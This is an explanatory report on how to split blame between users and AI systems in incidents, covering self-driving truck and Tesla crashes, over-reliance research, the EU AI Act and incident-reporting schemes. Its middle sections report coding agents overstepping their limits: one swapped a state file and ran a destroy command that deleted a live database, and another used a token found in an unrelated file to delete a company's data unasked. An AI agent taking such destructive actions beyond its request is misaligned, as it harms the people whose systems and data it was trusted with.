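The trial's models are also old, so its 34.5% is not an estimate of how people do with a chatbot in late 2026. OpenAI has phased out the model it contributed, and a spokesperson told the newspaper that ChatGPT's current models answer health questions significantly better and are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. If so, fewer of the details that users leave out of their first message will now cause harm.

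Perfect input would not have made the tested models safe to follow, because they recommended the wrong action in almost 44% of cases even with the full scenario.

### Tucson, 2022: a truck obeys an old command

On 6 April 2022, a truck with self-driving technology from TuSimple was travelling along Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, with a safety driver and a test engineer in the cab. When they tried to engage the automated driving system, the truck suddenly veered left across the motorway and hit a concrete barrier before the operator regained control, according to KGUN 9's *TuSimple reports April crash to NHTSA*. Nobody was injured.

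TuSimple told the regulator that the system "was not functional at that moment" because its computer unit had not completed its start-up. The Verge's *TuSimple reportedly tried to pass off a self-driving truck crash* (2022) quotes the company's conclusion that human error had led to "a failed attempt to engage the system".

According to an internal company report described in The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022), someone in the cab had not properly rebooted the system before engaging it. The computer still held a left-turn command from two and a half minutes earlier, which the software should have erased. When the crew engaged the system, the truck carried out the command.

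At 65 mph, a truck covers about 4.4 km in two and a half minutes, so by then the truck was well past the stretch of road for which the software had calculated the left turn.

Enough of the system came on to turn the wheel, but not enough to determine where the truck was going. The phrase "failed attempt to engage" is therefore an odd description, because if the attempt had failed completely, nothing would have happened when the crew pressed the button.

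Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told The Wall Street Journal that it was misleading to blame the whole accident on human error, and named three safeguards that were missing:

- The system should not let anyone engage it unless it is working properly.
- The truck should not respond to a command that is even a couple of hundredths of a second old.
- The system should not allow such a sharp turn at 65 mph.

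None of these requires the software to understand traffic. For the second, the computer can attach a time to every command and discard any that are too old. By the time a command was two hundredths of a second old, the truck would have moved about 60 cm since the calculation. The third needs only the truck's speed and the angle of the requested turn.

Published accounts don't explain why TuSimple's software lacked these checks. The internal report suggests that the system relied on the crew rebooting it to clear old commands, so this start-up step was the only protection against a swerve. At least the first check was feasible, because TuSimple added it after the crash. A former engineer at the company told the newspaper that the change was long overdue.

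TuSimple had a reasonable argument too. The two people in the cab were its own trained employees, and they engaged a system that was not ready. Transport Topics' *TuSimple Cleared by FMCSA Over 2022 Arizona Incident* reports that the company later said the federal trucking regulator had cleared it and imposed no penalties. But a company can escape a penalty even if its software is badly designed, and an error by the crew doesn't rule out an error by the engineers who wrote the software.

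The type of error depends on what the crew believed. If they thought the system had finished starting up, it was mode confusion. If they forgot the reboot, it was a lapse, and if they knew about it and ignored it, it was a violation. In all three cases the stale command was still a system fault, so the crash was not purely user error.

### An AI agent deletes the wrong infrastructure

An AI agent takes actions as well as producing text, so a faulty input can do damage before anyone reads the output. On 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move a website to Amazon's cloud. By the end of the evening, the agent had deleted the database of a different site, an online course platform with two and a half years of students' work. He described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on his newsletter alexeyondata.

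Grigorev managed his cloud services with Terraform, a program that builds and deletes them automatically. Terraform records everything it has built in a state file. He ran both sites from one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had advised him to keep them separate.

Grigorev had changed computers and left the Terraform state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of what already existed and started to build everything again. He noticed the long list of new items, stopped the process and told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those.

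While the agent was doing that, Grigorev fetched the old state file and pointed the agent to it so that it could compare the new items with the old ones. The agent unpacked the file and replaced the current one with it, but Grigorev didn't notice.

The agent then reported that it could not finish deleting the duplicates one by one and would use the command "terraform destroy" instead, which would be "cleaner and simpler". This seemed logical to Grigorev, since Terraform had created the duplicates, and he let it go ahead. But the command deletes everything listed in the state file, which now included the live course platform. It deleted the database along with its automatic backups.

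Amazon found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. He had upgraded his support plan to get faster help, and the upgrade added about 10% to his cloud bill.

Fortune traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That explains the duplicates, but not why the live database disappeared. Terraform created the duplicates because its state file was missing. Once that file was restored, the cleanup command could delete the live database too. If the agent had run the same command a little earlier, with the temporary state file in place, it would have deleted only what Terraform had just built.

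### Was the instruction or the agent at fault?

Grigorev's instruction was fairly clear. He wanted the agent to delete the new duplicates and leave the existing services alone, and he supplied the old file for comparison. By his account, the agent used the file for something else and then chose a command that covered far more than the duplicates. A competent human assistant given the same instruction would have been expected to check what the command would delete before running it.

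Grigorev nonetheless wrote that the incident was his fault, because he had relied too much on the agent and thought he could delegate destructive commands. Tom's Hardware likewise attributes the loss to improper supervision. Grigorev had overruled the agent's advice about separate setups, let it run commands on live systems, and read the message about "terraform destroy" without stopping the command. If he had reviewed a list of what the command would delete, he would probably have caught the mistake. He no longer lets the agent execute commands, and he runs every destructive one himself.

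Each explanation is right about a different step. The agent misapplied a clear instruction, and Grigorev had given it enough access for that mistake to destroy a database. He was also wrong about what the command would delete, which was a case of mode confusion because the screen showed the same words whichever state file was in use.

Permissions matter more with an agent than with an ordinary tool. The Stack reports that Amazon blamed the outage involving its coding agent, Kiro, on the engineer using a role with "broader permissions than expected". Amazon argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It could, but an engineer who types a delete command knows that they are deleting something. An agent chooses the command, so its permissions determine the worst it can do with an instruction that someone thought was harmless. Amazon now requires a second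 person to review access to live systems.

### Could a competent user have known?

These cases suggest separating a user's carelessness from poor product design by asking whether a competent user who saw the same interface would have known that the input was wrong.

Competence has to be judged by the standard of the people the product is meant for. A nurse who types pounds into a box marked "kg" should have known better, but if the box is marked only "weight", the designer has left her to guess the unit. The participant with the "terrible headache" was clearly competent by this standard, because a chatbot for the public can't assume medical training and nothing on the screen indicated that a crucial detail was missing.

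Grigorev is more at fault, because he is an experienced engineer, saw the word "destroy", and knew that the agent had access to the live platform. It is harder to blame him for the swapped file, because his account does not make clear how prominently the agent's output showed the change.

The test can also produce two results for one event. In April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds without being asked to delete anything. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, writes that the agent had found an access token in an unrelated file. He had created the token to manage web addresses, and says that the hosting company, Railway, gave no warning that it could also delete stored data. If that is correct, a competent user looking at that screen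 would not have known the token could do this.

The backups are a different matter. They were stored with the data and vanished with it, and Railway's documentation said that this would happen. Crane calls the fact "buried", but somebody who runs other companies' bookings might reasonably be expected to find out where the backups are. (Crane and Railway have since said that the data is back, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.)

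How far the TuSimple crew was at fault depends on what the display in the cab showed. If it indicated that the system was ready, they had no way to know that it wasn't. The mistake was much more clearly theirs if the display showed that the computer had not started up and they pressed the button anyway. In its published explanation, TuSimple blamed human error but did not say which of these the crew saw.

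## Whether training and warnings prevent user error

Lack of training may explain some user errors. Steven Schwartz might never have asked ChatGPT for precedents if someone had told him that it composes text instead of looking cases up. Lack of training is a weaker explanation for the truck crash in Tucson, because the two people in the cab were trained TuSimple employees.

"Lack of training" can refer to three different gaps:

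- The user doesn't know how the system works, as in Schwartz's case.
- The user doesn't know when the system fails. A radiologist may know that an AI tool makes mistakes and still not see that it is wrong about this mammogram.
- The user knows what to do and doesn't do it. Drivers know they have to stay awake, and some fall asleep anyway.

A short lesson can correct a false belief about how a system works. Teaching people to spot its failures is harder, because a wrong answer often looks just like a right one. A driver who falls asleep while using driver assistance probably still knows the rule about staying alert, so repeating it may achieve nothing.

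### What training improves

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a lesson in which people learned about language models by role-playing how developers train one. Afterwards they averaged 55.22 on an AI-literacy scale, compared with 51.44 for a control group. They did clearly better on the items about data and how AI works, but the groups did not differ significantly on the two items about AI persuasion.

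Questionnaires may be a poor way to measure whether such training works. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a workshop improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task but barely changed how they rated their own knowledge and skills. Those ratings predicted neither their behaviour nor their performance. An employer who surveys staff after a course could therefore miss a real improvement, or see higher ratings that make no difference to how staff work.

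What users are taught matters too. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* recommends correcting specific misconceptions. For example, many users don't realise that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. The paper also suggests plain summaries of how well a model is likely to perform, since a benchmark score of 85% means little to most people.

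Expertise in the subject helps people resist wrong advice, but not by much. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the online recruits 75.5%. The groups did not differ significantly when they had no AI advice, or when the AI gave its reasoning in writing. In the mammogram experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of moderately experienced radiologists from 81.3% to 24.8%, not much better than the beginners' result.

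### AI users who overestimate their own performance

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues asked 246 people in the United States to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had to consult GPT-4o at least once on each problem. On average, they got 12.98 right but thought they had got 16.50.

GPT-4o did help the people who used it. In an earlier study, 3,543 people who worked on the same problems without AI averaged 9.45. But GPT-4o alone averaged 13.65, slightly more than the people using it.

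Participants also estimated how many problems the AI would have solved by itself, and their average guess was 17.74. They overrated the AI by about 4 problems and themselves by about 3.5, so much of their overconfidence may have come from not knowing how often it was wrong. (The spread of the guesses implies that a few people entered impossible numbers above 20, so the average is probably a little too high.)

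They also had little sense of which answers were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence was 82 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong.

People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more, but the correlation was only 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Participants rated their own understanding, and those who overrate their knowledge may also overrate their test scores. The result suggests that technical knowledge doesn't protect people from overconfidence, but it doesn't show that AI education makes them more overconfident.

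In HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that AI literacy "might be very technical" and so not much help in using AI well. That would explain why knowing how a model works did not help participants notice its errors. Carelessness is a less likely explanation, because the researchers found the same pattern in a second study, where they paid 452 people to judge their own performance accurately.

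### Fairfield, 2026: a driver falls asleep

Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were dealing with a fatal crash on Interstate 80 near Fairfield and had closed four lanes with flares and cones. A Tesla drove through the closure at motorway speed and hit the back of a parked patrol car. Two officers standing behind the car ran clear, but two others inside it were seriously injured and spent the night in hospital.

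The driver told officers he had been asleep while using Full Self-Driving, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*. Investigators said he was not drunk.

It is less clear whether the system was on. EconoTimes' *Tesla Driver Said He Was Asleep Before I-80 Crash Injured Two Officers* (2026) notes that local news outlets gave conflicting accounts of what the CHP had established. It also reports that a CHP spokesperson said the brakes seemed to have been applied one to two seconds before the impact. The driver may have woken up and braked, or the car may have braked automatically. Either way it was too late, because a car at 65 mph would still be going about 30 mph after two seconds of hard braking.

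If the driver's account is accurate, he knew what to do and didn't do it. He may not have meant to fall asleep, but he committed a violation if he set out knowing he was exhausted or thought the car could drive itself while he napped. Licensed drivers know they must stay awake, and Tesla instructs them in its manual to remain attentive and ready to take control.

Training could have helped only if it had covered more than the rule. An instructor might explain that supervising a car gives a tired person less to do than driving it, and that drivers should stop at the first sign of drowsiness. Viviani (2026) reports in *Dashcam* that the CHP released video of the crash, hoping to warn drivers who take dangerous chances with these systems. The video might deter someone who plans to sleep on the way home, but it is less likely to prevent someone from dozing off unintentionally.

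People don't always behave as they expect to. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI for 33% of a set of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. For the easy versions, the figures were 20% and 38%. The study found no evidence that using AI saved time or effort. Employees' promises at the end of a training course to check the AI's work may be a poor guide to what they will do a month later.

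Experience can also make drivers less careful. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* describes a crash involving Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers. He had used Full Self-Driving for years and later said that he used to have "zero worries" at 20 mph on "autopilot". His experience did not prevent mode confusion. He wrongly assumed that the system was on and bent down to pick up his phone, and his car veered into oncoming traffic. He broke several bones and took full responsibility.

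Guy Mangiamele, who runs a firm that tests new cars, told reporters that Tesla's system might go 500 or 1,000 miles before it gets something wrong. At an average of 40 mph, a driver would have to watch for 25 hours to catch one error in 1,000 miles. A lesson on staying alert might take an hour, but every uneventful trip afterwards gives the driver another reason to think watching isn't necessary.

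### Driver monitoring

Driver monitoring doesn't depend on drivers remembering their training. A camera tracks the driver's eyes and head, or sensors check for hands on the wheel. If the driver stops paying attention, the car sounds an alarm, and some cars slow down and stop if the driver still doesn't respond. The drunk driver who fell asleep in Florida was in a car that stopped this way, but stopping on a highway creates a new danger.

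Designers have to decide how long the car should wait. Suppose it waits until the driver's eyes have been closed for 5 seconds, then sounds an alarm for 10 seconds before it slows down. At 65 mph it travels about 440 metres in those 15 seconds, far enough to go through a lane closure. A shorter wait would reduce this distance but produce more false alarms, for example when a driver squints into the sun. Drivers who get too many false alarms may ignore them or look for a way to switch them off.

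Monitoring can also miss a driver who looks attentive but is thinking about something else. It is better suited to the Fairfield driver, whose eyes would have been closed, than to someone who is watching the road and assumes the car has detected the cones.

### Product names

Drivers may first learn what a system does from its name. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for driver assistance. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) also quotes 2021 marketing that described the system as designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The department says the cars could not drive themselves then and still cannot.

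An administrative law judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The California DMV dropped the proposed suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot". On 17 February, the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced that Tesla had stopped using the term in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension. Tesla had already changed the other disputed name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which the DMV accepts as making clear that the driver has to supervise.

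Tesla has sued to overturn the ruling, arguing that the California DMV never proved that consumers were confused, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. Tesla has a point about the limits of the ruling, because a name can be misleading without causing crashes. An experiment could test whether the name affects drivers' attention by giving them the same system under different names and measuring how often they look away from the road.

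The new name still contains "Full Self-Driving", with only one word in brackets to indicate that this isn't literally true. Tesla's other messages can undermine that warning. Carscoops reports that the company described its system on social media as "a guardian angel for you", and quotes a 72-year-old owner who struggles to see at night and credits her Tesla with avoiding a pedestrian. She may be right, but someone who can't see the road well can't supervise the car properly.

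If the Fairfield driver was using Full Self-Driving, he fell asleep using a product labelled "Supervised". A better name can correct a false belief about what a car does, but it does much less to prevent errors by drivers who already understand this.

### Warnings, doubt and answering first

*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes two main ways designers of AI advice tools have tried to reduce over-reliance. One makes users weigh the evidence themselves, and the other shows them how reliable or certain the AI is.

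The simplest warning is a standing disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. It appears beside both right and wrong answers, so it can't help a user tell them apart. At best it makes people more sceptical of everything, which reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance.

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, which compared several ways of presenting the same AI's advice, shows this kind of trade-off in the opposite direction. Between the simplest display and the richest, the share of right advice that participants followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Participants trusted the AI more with the richest display but were no better at telling good advice from bad.

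Because the AI was right 75% of the time, the extra trust still raised their accuracy from about 62% to 67%. If the same rates held for a worse AI, the richer display would lower accuracy if the AI was right less than about 47% of the time.

Citations had a similar effect on the dermatologists studied by Chanda and colleagues. When the dermatologists had started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they accepted its answer 77% of the time if they saw a supporting citation and 34% if they did not. But they usually gave up their own correct answer when they saw a citation supporting a wrong one.

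If a warning had made those doctors as sceptical of every answer as they were of the unsupported ones, they would have avoided about 13 changes from right to wrong across the study's 736 decisions, but lost about 52 corrections. A hospital that measured only over-reliance would miss the lost corrections and judge the warning a success.

An uncertainty display can work better than a disclaimer because it varies with the answer. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, accurate expressions of doubt helped participants judge answers but not find better ones, so these displays are more useful to someone who can look things up or ask a colleague.

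Another method is to have users commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is one of several "cognitive forcing" techniques, which interrupt the habit of accepting whatever appears on the screen. The user has to examine the case independently, and a disagreement with the AI then shows that at least one of them is wrong.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer is not enough to protect people from its mistakes. Every doctor in Chanda and colleagues' study did this, but when the AI was wrong, they still gave up about a third of their right answers. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer immediately, so it's unclear whether answering first made this less common.

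Answering before seeing the AI's output also takes time. If a radiologist has to read every scan first, the hospital gets a second opinion but saves no reading time.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an "implicit answer" format, in which the AI gives advice that supports an answer but leaves the user to work out what it is. This requires some thought, but a user who follows a mistaken argument can still reach the wrong answer.

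Designers can prevent some errors, so users need no warning about them. A check that TuSimple added later stopped crews from engaging a system that was not ready, even if they forgot to reboot it. A court's filing system could automatically look up every citation and flag those it couldn't find. That would catch invented cases even when the lawyer had never heard of the problem, or knew about it and didn't check.

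### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes training partly a legal duty. Article 4, as adopted in 2024, requires providers (developers) and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff have "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The level depends on what staff already know and how they will use the system. The duty began to apply in February 2025. It covers people who work for an organisation or use AI on its behalf, but not members of the public who ask a chatbot about their own health.

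In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this duty on companies with a duty on the Commission and national governments to encourage AI literacy. The amendments adopted in 2026 started from that proposal, so employers should check the amended text rather than the 2024 wording.

Two other articles deal with human oversight of high-risk systems. European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples of these, including software that sorts CVs, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. Under Article 14, providers must design such systems so that the people overseeing them can:

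- understand what the system can and can't do
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article applies directly to cars, which have their own EU safety rules.

These two articles were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Parliament approved a postponement in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026) and the Council then gave its final approval (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), so deployers do not yet have to comply with the rules on trained overseers. Raposo,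 who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly gave Brussels more time.

The requirement to keep overseers aware of automation bias is probably the weakest part of Article 14. Someone can know about the bias and still be unable to tell which answer is wrong. The requirements for authority and support could do more if regulators interpret them to include time for checking outputs, since training would not help an insurance clerk whose quota leaves no time to check properly.

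Article 14 also contains a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. With some exceptions, including for policing, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This double check still works if one person is careless, but the same resemblance could fool both unless they also had to look for independent evidence.

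## How incident reports record the cause

A regulator choosing between better driver training and better software would want to know how many accidents users cause and how many the systems cause. Thousands of incident reports are public, but the forms that companies fill in after a crash mostly cover what happened and what was driving the car, not why it crashed. Researchers who assign causes later have to infer them from a few sentences or a news story.

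### California's collision form

Until spring 2026, companies testing self-driving cars in California reported collisions on form OL 316. They ticked either "Autonomous Mode" or "Conventional Mode" and described what happened. Other boxes covered the weather, the road, the type of collision and how each vehicle had been moving.

In 2018, a test driver in Mountain View took over from a self-driving van and collided with a motorcyclist while changing lanes. Waymo ticked "Conventional Mode" on the incident report, which was accurate for the moment of impact. Only the written description shows that the van had been driving itself until just before then. A count of the ticked boxes would group this crash with one in which an employee had been driving manually the whole time.

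The same tick would have been accurate for the 2016 crash in San Francisco, where Cruise's driver took over and hit a parked car, perhaps on a path the software had chosen. The mode box doesn't show whether the driver made a dangerous move or took over when the car was already in a dangerous position.

The form also had a list of "other associated factor(s)", its closest equivalent to a question about cause. The options included inattention, obscured vision, defective equipment and unfamiliarity with the road. Waymo appears to have left them all blank, including "none apparent". No option covered an unnecessary takeover or a false belief about what the automation would do, so a company reporting either would have had to tick "other" and explain.

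California's separate disengagement reports had a similar gap. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required it. Read literally, this definition excludes takeovers that safety did not require, including many mistaken overrides. The California DMV, however, says the rule covered precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies could blame their own drivers in their descriptions, but they did so in only one of the 41 disengagements that Song and colleagues studied.

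Since 28 April 2026, companies have had to report collisions on a new template that follows the federal rules, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). The old mode box now matters mainly for research on earlier crashes, such as the studies by Song and colleagues and by Chen and Shladover.

### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, requires named companies to report certain crashes anywhere in the United States. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency decided in May 2026 to keep the order unchanged for now and plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

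A crash falls under NHTSA's order if the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. At 65 mph, a car travels about half a mile (870 metres) in 30 seconds, so a crash can count even if the driver took over that far back. NHTSA says the 30 seconds allow for the handoff between car and driver and for "potential mode confusion". A much shorter window could miss crashes in which the driver took over badly or wrongly thought the car was still steering. But with a window this long, a report that the automation was "engaged" doesn't mean it was driving at the moment of impact.

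The definition of "engaged" also includes failed attempts to switch the automation on, so under the current wording a company could not leave out a crash like TuSimple's in Tucson by arguing that the system had never properly started.

The duty to report also depends on the damage and the type of automation:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
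| A vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, over $1,000 | Monthly | No report |
| Only property damage, up to $1,000, and the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly | No report |
| Only property damage, up to $1,000, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

These thresholds affect which user errors appear in the data. Suppose a safety driver takes over and brakes for no good reason, and the car behind hits the bumper, causing $800 of damage. The company does not have to report the crash. If the driver had instead swerved into the next lane and scraped another car, also causing $800 of damage, the company would have to report it. If an owner using driver assistance made either mistake, the crash would not appear in the data.

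NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines the fields that companies filled in under the previous version of the order, which covers nearly all the crashes Espeland analysed. The fields include the highest level of automation engaged during the 30 seconds, the type of operator (such as a consumer, a test driver in the car or a remote operator) and the car's movement before the crash (such as "changing lanes"), but there is no field for the cause.

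Researchers depend on the company's written narrative to find out whether, when and why a driver took over. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of this narrative confidential as business information.

The lack of a cause field is reasonable because the order is meant to alert NHTSA to possible defects, not to count user errors. A company that had to name a cause within five days would often be guessing. NHTSA can ask for more data if it opens an investigation, and it uses the reports partly to judge whether manufacturers have designed for foreseeable misuse.

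### What the MIT scheme counts as a human cause

The AI Incident Database covers all kinds of AI, and its entries come mainly from news reports. People submit incidents and editors review them, so an event can enter the database even if the company involved doesn't want it recorded.

Several classification schemes sit on top of these entries. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page describes one that comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks drawn from published sources. The scheme's causal part has three fields: which entity was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. The counts as of July 2026 were:

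| Field | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
| Timing | After deployment 958, before deployment 22, other 8 |

Each row adds up to 988, so each incident has just one main cause. That cause is AI in 71% of incidents and a human in 28%.

The 28% covers more than user error, because the "human" category includes people who choose poor training data or design a system maliciously, as well as those who use one improperly. The AI Incident Database also places 283 incidents under "malicious actors and misuse", slightly more than the 281 with a human cause. Either nearly all of those 283 have a human as their main cause, which would leave hardly any innocent mistakes among the 281, or many deliberate acts by people are listed with AI as the main cause.

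The reports classify 416 incidents as intentional, but only 289 have human or "other" as their main cause, so at least 127 must be both intentional and caused by AI. The definitions allow this because they count an outcome as intentional if it was expected from pursuing a goal, and they give the example of an AI programmed to deceive. A person had to program that AI, so at least some of the incidents attributed to AI probably also stem from human decisions. The 71% attributed to AI is therefore not a count of system malfunctions.

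The scheme has a category for "overreliance and unsafe use", within the domain of human-computer interaction. The five largest domains contain 948 incidents. If each incident has only one domain, the other two, human-computer interaction and social, economic and environmental harms, have 40 between them. Over-reliance and unsafe use would then account for at most 4% of incidents. The share is low partly because one event can fit several categories. A lawyer who files cases invented by a chatbot has over-relied on it, but a labeller could just as well choose "false or misleading information", which has 105 incidents.

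Earlier counts for AI and human causes were different. The database keeps growing, and its labels came from an automatic process that Simon Mylius developed, so new incidents or relabelling could change the totals. People may also confuse these counts with the MIT repository's own statistics, which describe risks discussed in documents rather than events that happened.

### Schemes that look for technical or human causes

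Another scheme in the database, called Goals, Methods and Failures, comes from Pittaras and McGregor (2022). It records what a system was meant to do, what technology it used and which technical failure led to the harm. News stories rarely contain enough technical detail to confirm the failure, so annotators can mark it as "potential" instead of "known".

The scheme helps engineers find faults that recur across products. But it has no human causes, so it would show zero user errors however many there were. If a nurse enters the wrong weight into a dosing app that works correctly, an annotator must either leave the failure blank or suggest a technical one, such as a missing input check. That suggestion might be a good one, but the record would omit the nurse's mistake.

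*Who Is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan et al., 2025) lists "user misinterpretation" and "over-trusting AI" among the causes of privacy and ethical incidents. These correspond roughly to misreading an output and over-reliance. Neither covers a driver who distrusts a system that is working correctly.

Agarwal and Nene use the broader label "human-related AI errors". It could cover both a nurse who misreads a recommendation and an engineer who mislabels training data. Those errors need different remedies, so a hospital could not use a total for the whole category to decide whether to retrain its nurses or change its supplier.

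*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework that divides the causes of incidents into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page; and cognitive factors, such as an agent misunderstanding a request. It also lists the evidence an investigator would need, including logs of the agent's activity and information about its tools.

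The framework suits the case of Alexey Grigorev, whose coding agent deleted a live database. The swapped state file and the agent's broad permissions were context, and the agent's choice of a command that went far beyond his request was a cognitive failure. An investigator could record all three without choosing between them. Logs could also show how clearly the agent had told him about the swapped file. But "cognitive" covers only the agent's reasoning, so Grigorev's own mistake, approving the command without checking what it would delete, would probably have to go under context.

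### What 499 generative AI incidents show

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classified 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC. Two researchers worked through a tenth of the incidents together, labelled the rest separately and then settled every disagreement. They could give an incident more than one cause.

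They found use-related causes in 301 incidents, or 60%, far more than the 118 with causes in development and evaluation. That might suggest that most of the harm from generative AI is the user's fault, and in a sense it is, but very little of it is user error:

| Use-related cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 |
| Improper use | 23 |
| Contested use, where it is unclear whether anyone used AI | 7 |

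(The rows add up to 308, presumably because some incidents have more than one of these causes.)

Malicious use was mostly deepfakes for impersonation, political deception, pornography and fraud. Undisclosed use included students who cheated and organisations that replaced human artists without saying so. Most of these people acted deliberately. Improper use, the closest category to user error, accounted for 23 of the 499 incidents, or about 5%.

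Even that category doesn't match user error exactly. Li and colleagues define improper use as using AI for a task that needs professional training or has industry standards, without properly reviewing the output. A traveller who trusts a chatbot about visa rules and gets turned away at the border has made a user error, but probably not one that counts as improper use. The researchers blamed nine incidents on the product's release, because the developer had not been clear about the model's limits or had failed to anticipate how people would use it. Some of these may also be user errors, and they sound like design-induced ones.

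When somebody presented a court with false information from an AI, Li and colleagues recorded two causes, hallucination and improper use. The system produced the false information and the user failed to check it. They argue that both failures were necessary for the harm.

Lawyer Steven Schwartz's reliance on court cases that ChatGPT had invented involved both user error and a system fault. Because one incident can have several causes, the shares for different causes can add up to more than 100%. If user error is recorded in 5% of incidents, the system was not necessarily the only cause of the other 95%.

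The researchers did not treat every hallucination this way. They found 56 incidents with hallucination and 23 with improper use, so at least 33 of the hallucination incidents involved no improper use. Some of the users in those incidents may have had no realistic way to check the output, and others may have been careless with a task that fell outside the definition of improper use.

Studies of incident databases can also contradict each other. Li and colleagues found that most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, and that malicious use was the most common cause. Velázquez and colleagues, whose 639 incidents covered AI of all kinds, found that most of the harm fell on the person using the system and was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which is plausible because a deepfake is usually meant to harm someone else. Some of the disagreement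 may also come from the method, since Velázquez and colleagues used different categories and had language models do the classifying.

### The Mountain View crash under each scheme

The 2018 crash shows how much the answer depends on the record. Only the first row below is a real entry. The other rows apply each scheme's definitions to the known facts, including those of the federal order, which did not exist until 2021.

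| Record or scheme | Probable entry | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| California collision form | Conventional mode | A human was driving |
| Federal crash-reporting order | Automated driving engaged within 30 seconds, test driver in the vehicle, changing lanes | A self-driving car crashed |
| MIT causal scheme | Human, unintentional, before deployment | A person made a mistake during development |
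| Goals, Methods and Failures | Self-driving, no known technical failure | The cause is unknown, or there was none |
| Hadan and colleagues | Perhaps "user misinterpretation", but not "over-trusting AI" | The driver misunderstood the situation |
| Agarwal and Nene | Human-related AI error | Somebody made a mistake |
| Framework for agent incidents | At most a contextual factor, pending the software's logs | More evidence is needed |
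| Li and colleagues | Not included, because the van did not use generative AI | Nothing |

The first two rows are both true, though they seem to contradict each other. The van was driving itself at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, but a person was driving at the moment of impact. People could therefore cite the federal entry to argue that self-driving cars are dangerous, or California's to argue that human drivers are.

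The timing label in the MIT scheme can depend on how the labeller defines deployment. The AI Incident Database treats a product as deployed once end users, and not just its developers, are using it. Under that definition, a test van with an employee at the wheel would be "before deployment". But a labeller who counts the employee as a user, or who thinks any vehicle on a public road has been deployed, would choose "after".

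The human label also depends on a judgement that the scheme doesn't record. Waymo's driver made the lane change, so a labeller might naturally name him as the main cause. Another could stress that the company had put him in a seat where he couldn't see what the software was planning. None of these entries would show whether his decision to take over was reasonable.

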